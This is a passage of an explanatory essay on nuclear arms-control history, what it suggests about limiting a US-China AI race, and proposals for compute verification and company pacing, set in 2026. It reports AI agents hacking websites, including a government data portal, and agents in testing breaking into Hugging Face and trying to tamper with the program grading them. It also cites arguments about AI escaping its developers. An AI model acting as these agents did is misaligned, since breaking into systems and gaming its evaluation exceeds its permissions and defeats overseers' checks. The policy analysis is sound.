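| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads on each side | Notifications, data exchanges, inspections, satellites |

The 1963 test ban left out underground tests because the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on how to check for them. A test in the air leaves radioactive debris that aircraft can collect downwind, but an underground test may leave only a tremor, and in the early 1960s scientists couldn't reliably tell a small one from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year at suspicious sites, and the Soviet Union offered two or three. They settled for banning the tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory.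 Radioactive fallout declined, but both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear states. It commits them to negotiate towards disarmament, and the other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. To check this promise, the International Atomic Energy Agency has each country declare its nuclear material, which inspectors weigh, seal and film to see whether any has gone missing. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb.

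Auditing declared material doesn't reveal an undeclared plant. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret bomb programme while the agency was checking the country's declared sites. In 1997 the agency introduced a stronger agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to sign it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

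The 1972 agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) relied on satellites and other equipment that each side operated from outside the other's territory to check compliance. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its missiles from them. A satellite photograph can show a missile silo but can't show how many warheads are inside the missile, so the agreements limited launchers. Both countries then fitted several warheads to each missile, and the number of their long-range warheads more than doubled during the 1970s.

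SALT II, which the two leaders signed in 1979, dealt with this using a counting rule. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with several warheads, every missile of that type counted as having several, so nobody had to look inside each one. The United States never ratified the treaty, though both countries broadly kept to it for several years.

The INF (Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces) Treaty banned a whole class of missiles, which made checking easier because a single banned missile was proof of a violation. Inspectors watched the United States and the Soviet Union destroy 2,692 missiles by 1991. American inspectors worked for years outside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, checking outgoing loads because part of a permitted missile looked like part of a banned one. The United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which Russia denied.

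New START limited warheads directly and also allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 800 launchers in all, as The Kyiv Independent's *New START expires, frees US, Russia from decades of nuclear arms restrictions* (2026) explains. Each side told the other whenever it moved a nuclear weapon, and they exchanged more than 25,000 notifications over 15 years, according to NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026). Each could also carry out up to 18 inspections a year. An inspector picked a missile, and its owner removed the nose cone but covered the warheads, so the inspector could count them without learning their design. This partly resolved the conflict between openness and security that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan, because inspectors only had to count the warheads to check compliance.

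New START also counted each bomber as one warhead, even though some could carry many. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia has about 1,796 deployed long-range warheads, but this total includes about 200 at bomber bases, so it can't be compared directly with the treaty's limit of 1,550. The estimate for missiles alone is about 1,596, slightly above the limit, but the difference is small enough to be an estimation error, which only inspections could rule out.

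### How long verification took to build

In 1955 the Soviet Union rejected an American proposal that each side let the other photograph its territory from the air. The refusal mattered less after 1960, when the United States got its first useful satellite photographs, because satellites could photograph a country without its permission. The two superpowers agreed to limit nuclear tests in 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima. They agreed to limit missiles in 1972 and to allow regular inspections of each other's missile bases in 1987.

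Agreements followed two crises. In October 1962, Soviet missiles in Cuba brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The two countries agreed on a direct communications link the following June and signed the test ban in August. In late 1983, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons alarmed Soviet intelligence, though historians disagree about how close it came to causing a war. The two countries signed the INF Treaty in 1987.

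Neither crisis was enough to produce a treaty by itself. Negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the public had worried about fallout since 1954, when an American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The INF Treaty depended heavily on Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985 and accepted inspections that his predecessors had refused. That year he and Ronald Reagan declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Their talks at Reykjavik in 1986 collapsed over Reagan's planned missile shield, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* recounts, but they signed the INF Treaty in 1987. It would also be dangerous to rely on a crisis to produce an agreement, since these crises look useful partly because they ended without a nuclear war.

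Verification could work without catching every violation. In 1988 the American negotiator Paul Nitze said the standard was to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the cheater any benefit. The acceptable delay therefore depended on how quickly cheating could give an advantage. With thousands of warheads on each side, a few hidden ones changed little, so a slow or imperfect check could be good enough. The limit on delay in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing follows the same logic.

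### What has applied since February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without binding limits on their long-range weapons for the first time in over half a century. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections had stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and that Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 while promising to respect the limits. Russia also stopped exchanging the required data that year, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). For the treaty's last three years, each side therefore had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to judge whether the other was respecting the limits.

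Putin had offered in 2025 to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump instead called for a new treaty that would include China. China has about 600 warheads and says it won't negotiate until the two larger powers have made substantial cuts. Russia wants any wider treaty to cover Britain and France.

Adding a third country makes a balance harder to define. If the United States wants to match Russia and China combined, and Russia wants to match the United States, both can be satisfied only if China has no nuclear weapons.

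In February, the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they talked. The two countries also agreed to restore high-level contact between their armed forces. But when the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source as saying there was no dialogue and Russia saw no point in making new proposals.

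On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and repeated the 1985 declaration that a nuclear war can't be won. They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable or limits, according to Mint. The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the 1963 test ban remain in force, but no treaty now limits how many nuclear weapons the United States, Russia or China can deploy.

### How well does the comparison with AI hold?

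Some campaigners treat nuclear history as a guide for AI. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* argues that SALT did little to reduce arsenals but prepared the way for treaties that did, so even weak early AI agreements could be worthwhile. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than giving one powerful body a monopoly.

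Others think the nuclear comparison is misleading. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that nuclear arms control is the wrong model for AI. Nuclear technology needs visible facilities and has few other uses, while military and civilian AI are often the same thing. Inspecting one would expose the other, so they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Sarah Kreps objects to treating AI only as a weapon. She describes it as "cognitive infrastructure" that could help states predict one another's behaviour, and thinks a faster, more open race might be safer than a long period of uncertainty. Miles Brundage replies, in effect, that speed is the danger because it encourages developers to cut corners.

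Several parts of the nuclear history seem likely to apply to AI:

- Countries can race because of mistaken beliefs about a rival. While a developer's newest models are unreleased, outsiders can misjudge its progress in either direction.
- Inspections can reveal too much. An inspector in an AI laboratory might learn valuable training methods, just as an inspector in the Soviet Union might have found targets for bombers.
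- The order of concessions can decide whether an agreement is possible. A country that is ahead in AI will want to give up its lead last, and a country that is behind will hesitate to reveal its position first.
- Competition moves to whatever a treaty leaves out. After the SALT freeze on launchers, countries added warheads. If a treaty limited chips, developers could put more effort into using each chip efficiently.

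Zaidi and Dafoe list many ways in which AI differs from nuclear technology. These differences matter most for limiting a race:

- Governments owned nuclear weapons and could promise to limit them. Private companies build most advanced AI, so a government would have to control its own companies before it could make a credible promise to another country.
- In Richardson's terms, nuclear weapons imposed a drag because they cost money and earned nothing, while AI, with its many civilian uses, can pay for its own expansion. The drag may be weak or even work in reverse.
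- Inspectors could count silos, bombers and warheads. They can count chips and data centres too, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy or move in secret. How far the physical equipment makes up for this is a central question in the verification of AI agreements.
- A nuclear explosion either happens or doesn't. AI capabilities improve gradually, and a model's developers may not know everything it can do. Extra nuclear weapons also add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, while nobody has identified a similar point at which more capable AI would stop being useful.
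- A stored bomb endangers its owner mainly through war or a rare accident, whereas a developer that loses control of a powerful AI could suffer the consequences itself. That gives even a selfish developer a reason for restraint, but only if it believes the danger is real. The accident risks of AI are subtler and depend more on theory than the effects of a bomb. The governments that negotiated in 1946 had seen what happened to Hiroshima, and they still couldn't agree.

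## Can rival states limit an AI race?

American officials often speak of an AI race with China as a fact. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote both in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, but doubt that China is running the same race.

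### What is the race for?

Countries may compete to sell the most AI, to make the best use of it in their factories and armed forces, or to be first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. A country that comes second in sales or adoption still benefits from AI. Only the race to superintelligence closely resembles the formal models in which the winner takes nearly everything.

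China clearly competes on sales and adoption. In 2017 its government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets for how widely the country should use AI devices and agents. The evidence that it is racing to superintelligence is weaker, and Rendall and colleagues conclude that it doesn't yet appear determined to do so. Some Chinese companies do name superintelligence as a goal, as Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, did in September 2025. The government could also change course quickly, because the chips and engineers that serve customers can also train more capable models.

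### Can talk of a race start one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. Officials who believe a rival is racing will spend more and treat safety rules as a handicap. The rival sees the spending and responds, which seems to prove the officials right. Talk of winning also makes it harder to propose cooperation, because any concession looks like a defeat.

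In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence. He also argued that Americans who wanted faster development and lighter regulation found the claim useful.

The missile gap shows that a false belief about a rival can set off a build-up. It is harder to show that calmer language would prevent one. Companies would still spend heavily on AI to win customers even if no politician had ever mentioned China, and talk of a race may partly describe a rivalry that already exists. Leaders can also use the language of a race while they negotiate. At the press conference where he proposed safeguards with China, Trump also repeated the slogan, as "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence",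 his administration's name for AI in general.

### Keeping the lead

The Trump administration says the United States should stay ahead in AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A lead could also leave time for safety work, as in the 2013 race model.

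The main tool is export controls, which limit what companies may sell abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. In November 2026 the best Nvidia chip China could buy under licence was the H200, a step below the company's most advanced. On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted remote access, which lets Chinese companies rent chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them.

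Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in making chips, but Mozilla estimates that China's AI models are only a few months behind. One reason for the smaller gap may be distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, a White House memorandum accused groups based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Chip controls do little to stop this, because distillation takes far less compute than building the stronger model did.

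Chips also get past the controls. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent criticised the Commerce Department for not blacklisting Megaspeed International, a company tied to an executive whom the government is investigating for possible chip smuggling.

A more serious objection is that controls may strengthen the rival they are meant to slow. Chinese commentators in Asia Times (2026) predicted that more curbs would push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was building up its own chip industry. Trump wanted to sell China only older chips but said after his November trip that without American chips, "they'll make them themselves", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The controls may still be worthwhile if Chinese chips stay scarce and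 inferior for years, but they help less as the Chinese industry improves.

A lead also makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to work on safety. The same administration has promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" in order to win, so it may use its lead to get further ahead.

### Negotiating a limit

*The Manhattan Trap* (Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman follow that assumption through:

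- If one state is about to gain a decisive advantage, its rivals may attack before it does. The race would then bring on the war that the advantage was supposed to prevent or win.
- An AI strong enough to overpower a nuclear state might also be strong enough to escape its developers, especially if they had hurried.
- Whoever controlled it at home would hold more power than elections and courts could check. A democracy that raced to protect itself might lose its democracy by winning.

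If superintelligence would not be so powerful, these dangers are smaller, but there is also less reason to race. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt.

Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the history of arms races. They add that at most one side can win, and that the winner might not be the United States. They also explain why a war could start even if neither side wanted one. Planes and missiles are easy to count, but tests of AI capabilities are often wrong, so two governments could each believe they were ahead. A government might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already broken into its systems. A government that feared AI could soon find its missile submarines might fire sooner. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, doubts this last danger because he thinks countermeasures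 could defeat even a superintelligence.

Someone who favours racing could accept that superintelligence would be decisive but still think that its developers could control it and that China wouldn't risk a nuclear war to stop them. The argument against racing therefore depends on how likely one thinks loss of control and nuclear war are. Even if both governments agreed that a race was worse than mutual restraint, neither would hold back without a way to verify that the other was doing the same.

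Many experts expect no such agreement soon. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for Trump to approve talks. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that the two countries exchange technical practices on shared dangers, such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, and leave out export controls and access to American models. This much smaller aim would be easier to agree on, but it wouldn't limit the race.

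### Threatening sabotage

Another proposal needs no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state trying to seize sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

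A rival would start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, it could threaten to physically attack the data centre or its power supply. Data centres are large and hard to defend, so Hendrycks and his co-authors thought states were already close to this position. To make it more stable, they suggested that governments build data centres far from cities and make clear how they would escalate. Neither side has to trust the other, because neither gains much by starting a project that the other can wreck.

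Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state that wants to sabotage a rival's AI project has to act before the rival finishes a system that may be hidden from outsiders. A state that strikes too early may start a war over an ordinary commercial model. If it waits until the model is finished, the rival will already have copied the file elsewhere. Fear of sabotage would also lead both sides to hide and fortify their projects, which would make the timing even harder to judge.

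AI agents that attack computers without orders add another danger. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November 2026, pointed out that the United States and China had no clear way to assure each other that a similar incident between them wasn't a deliberate attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute in Beijing, warns that a country could mistake such an incident for intentional escalation. That mistake is more likely between governments that already expect sabotage. A state that relies on this kind of deterrence therefore needs a good hotline at least as much as one that relies on a treaty.

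### Sharing technology

A leader could also persuade its rival to leave the race by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models such a bargain. In the model, a leader and a laggard both do research, which brings immediate benefits but sometimes causes accidents that harm both. Whoever reaches "transformative" AI first gains a large advantage, and the other loses. The laggard agrees to drop the dangerous line of research, and the leader shares its other discoveries.

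Sharing technology with the laggard works better than paying it to stop racing. If the leader pays everything at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, the laggard falls further behind while it waits, and once it is too far behind to compete, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it refuses the deal. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to return to the race, so the leader still has a reason to keep its promise. The laggard also avoids repeating the leader's mistakes, because the leader has already tested the technology it shares.

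Whether the leader and the laggard can strike a bargain depends partly on the size of the gap between them. When modest advances in AI bring little benefit, the leader can persuade the laggard to accept a deal if the laggard is far enough behind. When those advances are valuable and the final prize is large, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. In some conditions, the bargain works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager found that a bargain can hold even when neither side can fully check what the other is doing.

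Their real-world example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build a bomb and nine have done so, far fewer than many people expected in the early 1960s. Stafford and Trager think this help was an important reason why countries such as Egypt and Ukraine went without nuclear weapons. They acknowledge that alliances also played a part, since a country under another's nuclear protection has less need for its own weapons.

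Critics of the treaty worry that civilian help spread the skills for making weapons. This objection is stronger for AI, because its civilian and military uses are harder to separate. The United States is also limiting access to AI rather than sharing it, by restricting chips and trying to stop distillation.

Safety knowledge is easier to share than capabilities. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Even these exchanges need care, because a detailed test for whether a model can help make a biological weapon may reveal something about how to make one.

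*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposes a permanent international body that would certify countries whose laws meet common safety standards, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation regulators. Member countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries or to sell those countries chips. The body could work without inspecting every company, but it would need the largest economies as members, since a trade ban by small countries would have little effect on the United States or China.

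No existing international body has the power to limit an AI race. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025 to assess evidence, and government AI safety institutes formed a network in 2024 without China. China proposed its own world AI cooperation organisation in 2025. Asia Times reported that a year later China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South. The United States and China could therefore end up leading separate groups.

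### What could inspectors count?

Any limit would probably apply to compute, because large training runs need many chips in one place or in a few connected places. Suppose two countries ban runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, the size above which California's law treats a model as a frontier model. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, of which a training run might use 40%. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip does:

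10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²¹ operations

A run of 10²⁶ operations in that time would need about 32,000 chips. Including servers and cooling, each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the site would need about 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. Satellites can detect a building that size and its cooling equipment, and power companies know who uses that much electricity. Few companies can make the chips or the machines that print them, so inspectors could also count chips as they leave the factory.

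Algorithms are much harder to count. An idea that halves the compute needed for training may fit in a short document, and a few researchers can test it on a small number of chips. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 32,000 chips to train today would take 4,000 in two years and 500 in four. Five hundred chips draw about as much power as a large office building, and satellites would not find them. A compute limit therefore gets weaker every year unless the parties keep lowering it.

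Counting chips also doesn't show what they are used for, since the same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a way to check. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep records of its training runs. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their fingerprints and rerun parts of the training to check the records. They wouldn't need to inspect every chip. If 1% of the chips held evidence of an undeclared run, a random check of 300 would find at least one about 95% of the time. But inspectors can only pick from chips they know about, so the method needs a reliable register of who owns which chips.

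A chip's location is easier to check. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if a trusted server sends a chip a message and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 km away. A slow reply doesn't prove the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install.

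| Method | What it can show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, power use, customs records | Large data centres and chip shipments | Already in use, without any AI treaty |
| Location checks by signal delay | That a chip is in or near a declared place | Software exists, optional for customers |
| Inspections of declared data centres | How many chips a site has | Familiar from nuclear treaties, proposed for AI |
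| Monitors on the cables between chips | Whether chips are training a large model | Proposed |
| Fingerprints saved by chips | Which training runs took place | Proposed |
| Protected whistleblowers and staff interviews | Hidden sites and secret research | Some national laws protect whistleblowers, proposed for treaties |

Mauricio Baker and colleagues reviewed methods of verifying compliance in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They concluded that states could eventually combine several largely independent checks, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to cheat, but that researchers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. Whistleblowers may be the best defence against secret research, since it still requires skilled people, but they would take a far greater personal risk in some countries than in others.

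As with nuclear treaties, these checks would only have to reveal cheating early enough for the other side to respond. The time available for this shrinks as AI progress speeds up.

Export controls that slow China now could make a later agreement harder to verify by pushing China to build its own chip industry. Inspectors can count chips most easily when both countries buy them from the same few suppliers. As China makes more of its own, other countries will know less about how many it has.

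### From a summit to a hotline

Official talks have so far dealt with communication, not the pace of AI development. The two countries first held government talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden. Because those talks stalled, MacCarthy and Schonander want future delegations to combine senior officials with technical experts.

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation in May 2026 and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The first round took place that September alongside trade negotiations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) noted that Trump was publicly rejecting such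 guardrails at the time.

At their Washington summit days later, the leaders agreed on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents and on a regular dialogue, with the next meeting in November. They didn't publicly define an incident. It could mean a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash, as the investor Stephen Wu pointed out before the next summit, and nobody had said who would answer alerts on each side.

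China has supported talks on AI risk but has not taken up the calls for a slowdown that Amodei and others made in September. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, described three possible subjects for the US-China AI talks in November: how to grade AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to give more countries a voice. It also suggested consequences for failing to report incidents. None of these measures would limit how fast either country develops AI, but a shared definition of a serious risk would help if they ever negotiated a limit.

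In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a Caixin article on the same talks, Gilad Abiri suggested discussing what developers must do before they release a system, which is a more demanding subject. That would come closer to a common rule, because every developer would have to spend time on a required test.

### Human control of military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new American chip restrictions, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own. Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ.

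VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement on military AI appears in no written statement from the talks. Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no limits on military systems. The agreement Bessent described is broader than the one Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

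The agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI is also vague about what human control requires. A human is involved whether a commander confirms each target or approves a whole operation once and leaves every strike to the software. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI so that they can decide faster than their enemies. Under that pressure, an officer with seconds to decide may approve whatever the machine recommends. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work. Compliance would be harder to check than the number of chips a country has, because a software update could remove human control from a weapon without changing anything an inspector could see.

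A promise like this may still have some value, because officers who want to keep a human in charge can cite it against colleagues who don't. But Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear state would keep it, since the Soviet Union built a system to help launch its missiles if its leaders were dead, and a state that is losing ground may find automation tempting.

The Shenzhen summit was separate from the dialogue that the two governments had promised for November. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, the governments confirmed 27 November as the date, and their teams had discussed the agenda and participants online and in person. Abiri's article of 24 November also described the round as upcoming. Because both articles were written before 27 November, they don't show whether the delegations met or agreed on anything, so the dialogue's only established results are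 those of September. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

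## Can rival companies slow down together?

A few companies could slow AI development long before governments agree on a treaty. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have all called AI a serious danger to humanity. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asked why the four couldn't simply talk to one another and agree to slow down. By mid-September all four had publicly backed some form of slowdown, but by the end of November they had announced no joint limit. They hadn't agreed on what "slower" means, and American law may forbid them from making such an agreement.

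### From pausing to pacing

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer did so. Elon Musk signed the letter and launched xAI within months. In 2025 the institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely. More than 50,000 people signed the 2025 call, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

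Employees of the leading developers asked for much less in the next letter, "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that society might need more time, but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

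Fortune (2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to word the letter and that he had discussed the need for pacing with the White House, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories included many senior people but only a small share of the workforce. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes a rough count in which about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff had signed.

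Mowshowitz thinks the letter drew wide support because its request was modest, and people could sign without believing that the time to slow down had come. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter was too soft. He wrote that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed like that about it.

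### What Amodei proposed

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and called for slower progress now. One reason was that AI was speeding up AI development. The other was that in July, agents OpenAI was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and tried to tamper with the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he didn't explain how he reached this forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards for the test.

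His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer accepts embedded evaluators, who can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed to the first step alone, but the second and third depend on others. For the third, Amodei described four levels of agreement, which NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* summarises. Countries would start by banning the most dangerous uses, such as developing biological weapons, and then require safety tests before release. Later they might limit AI's role in improving AI, and finally the overall pace of development. He considered the first two levels more achievable.

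Amodei thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to show the faults that now worry him. He compared studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do show these faults, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He would use the time to run systems more securely, improve alignment (making models do what their developers intend), study what happens inside models, and develop better tests.

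On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for a law. Some repeat his June call for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The main additions concern the speed of AI development. The table separates what Anthropic says it has done, what it has promised and what Amodei wants the law to require of every frontier developer. It draws on Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

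| Subject | Done | Promised | Asked of every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assesses risks before more powerful training runs | – | Assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and report serious incidents |
| Testing and release | Paused general release of new frontier models | No general release until it detects misuse better | Tests by government or licensed testers, with a power to block training, internal use or release |
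| Embedded evaluators | Has begun working with them | Lasting, employee-like access | The same access |
| AI that improves AI | – | A new frontier model does no capability research for 14 days | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Pace of training | Put off its next model's main training run, due in November | No start before January, or later if safety work is behind | No model above set capability levels without matching gains in safety |
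| Staff | Moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security | More than 100 others to follow | – |

Amodei calls the voluntary measures experiments, not permanent commitments. He wants the law to apply only to frontier developers, to leave them liable for harm they cause through carelessness, and to set a minimum that individual states may exceed. That last point is hard to reconcile with a draft bill from Anthropic that leaked earlier in the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that the draft would have overridden so much state law that it wasn't clearly better than no bill.

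### What would "slower" mean?

Companies could slow down in several ways, and a company that slows down in one can speed up in another.

**Less compute for capability research.** An evaluator inside a company could use its computing records to add up the chip-hours that go to each project. Deciding which projects count as capability research is harder, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it more capable. A limit on capability research's share of compute would also weaken quickly. If a company halves that share but its total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumed, the research has as much compute as before within half a year. A fixed limit on the chip-hours for capability research avoids this, but better algorithms still let researchers do more with the same chips.

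Companies could agree to leave longer gaps between models. Outsiders can check release dates but not when training started, and a rule would have to define what counts as a new model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models on 9 November, after it had disclosed a delay in training its next one. According to Freedom Bunker, Dianne Penn, a product head at Anthropic, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing." Fewer releases wouldn't necessarily slow progress, since a company could make each one a bigger advance.

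**Releasing models later** is the kind of slowdown the public can check most easily, and it gives testers more time. But the company can still use the model internally, including to build the next one. A rule on release dates therefore reduces misuse by customers more than it slows research. Freedom Bunker, citing people familiar with internal debates, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more capable than anything they have sold.

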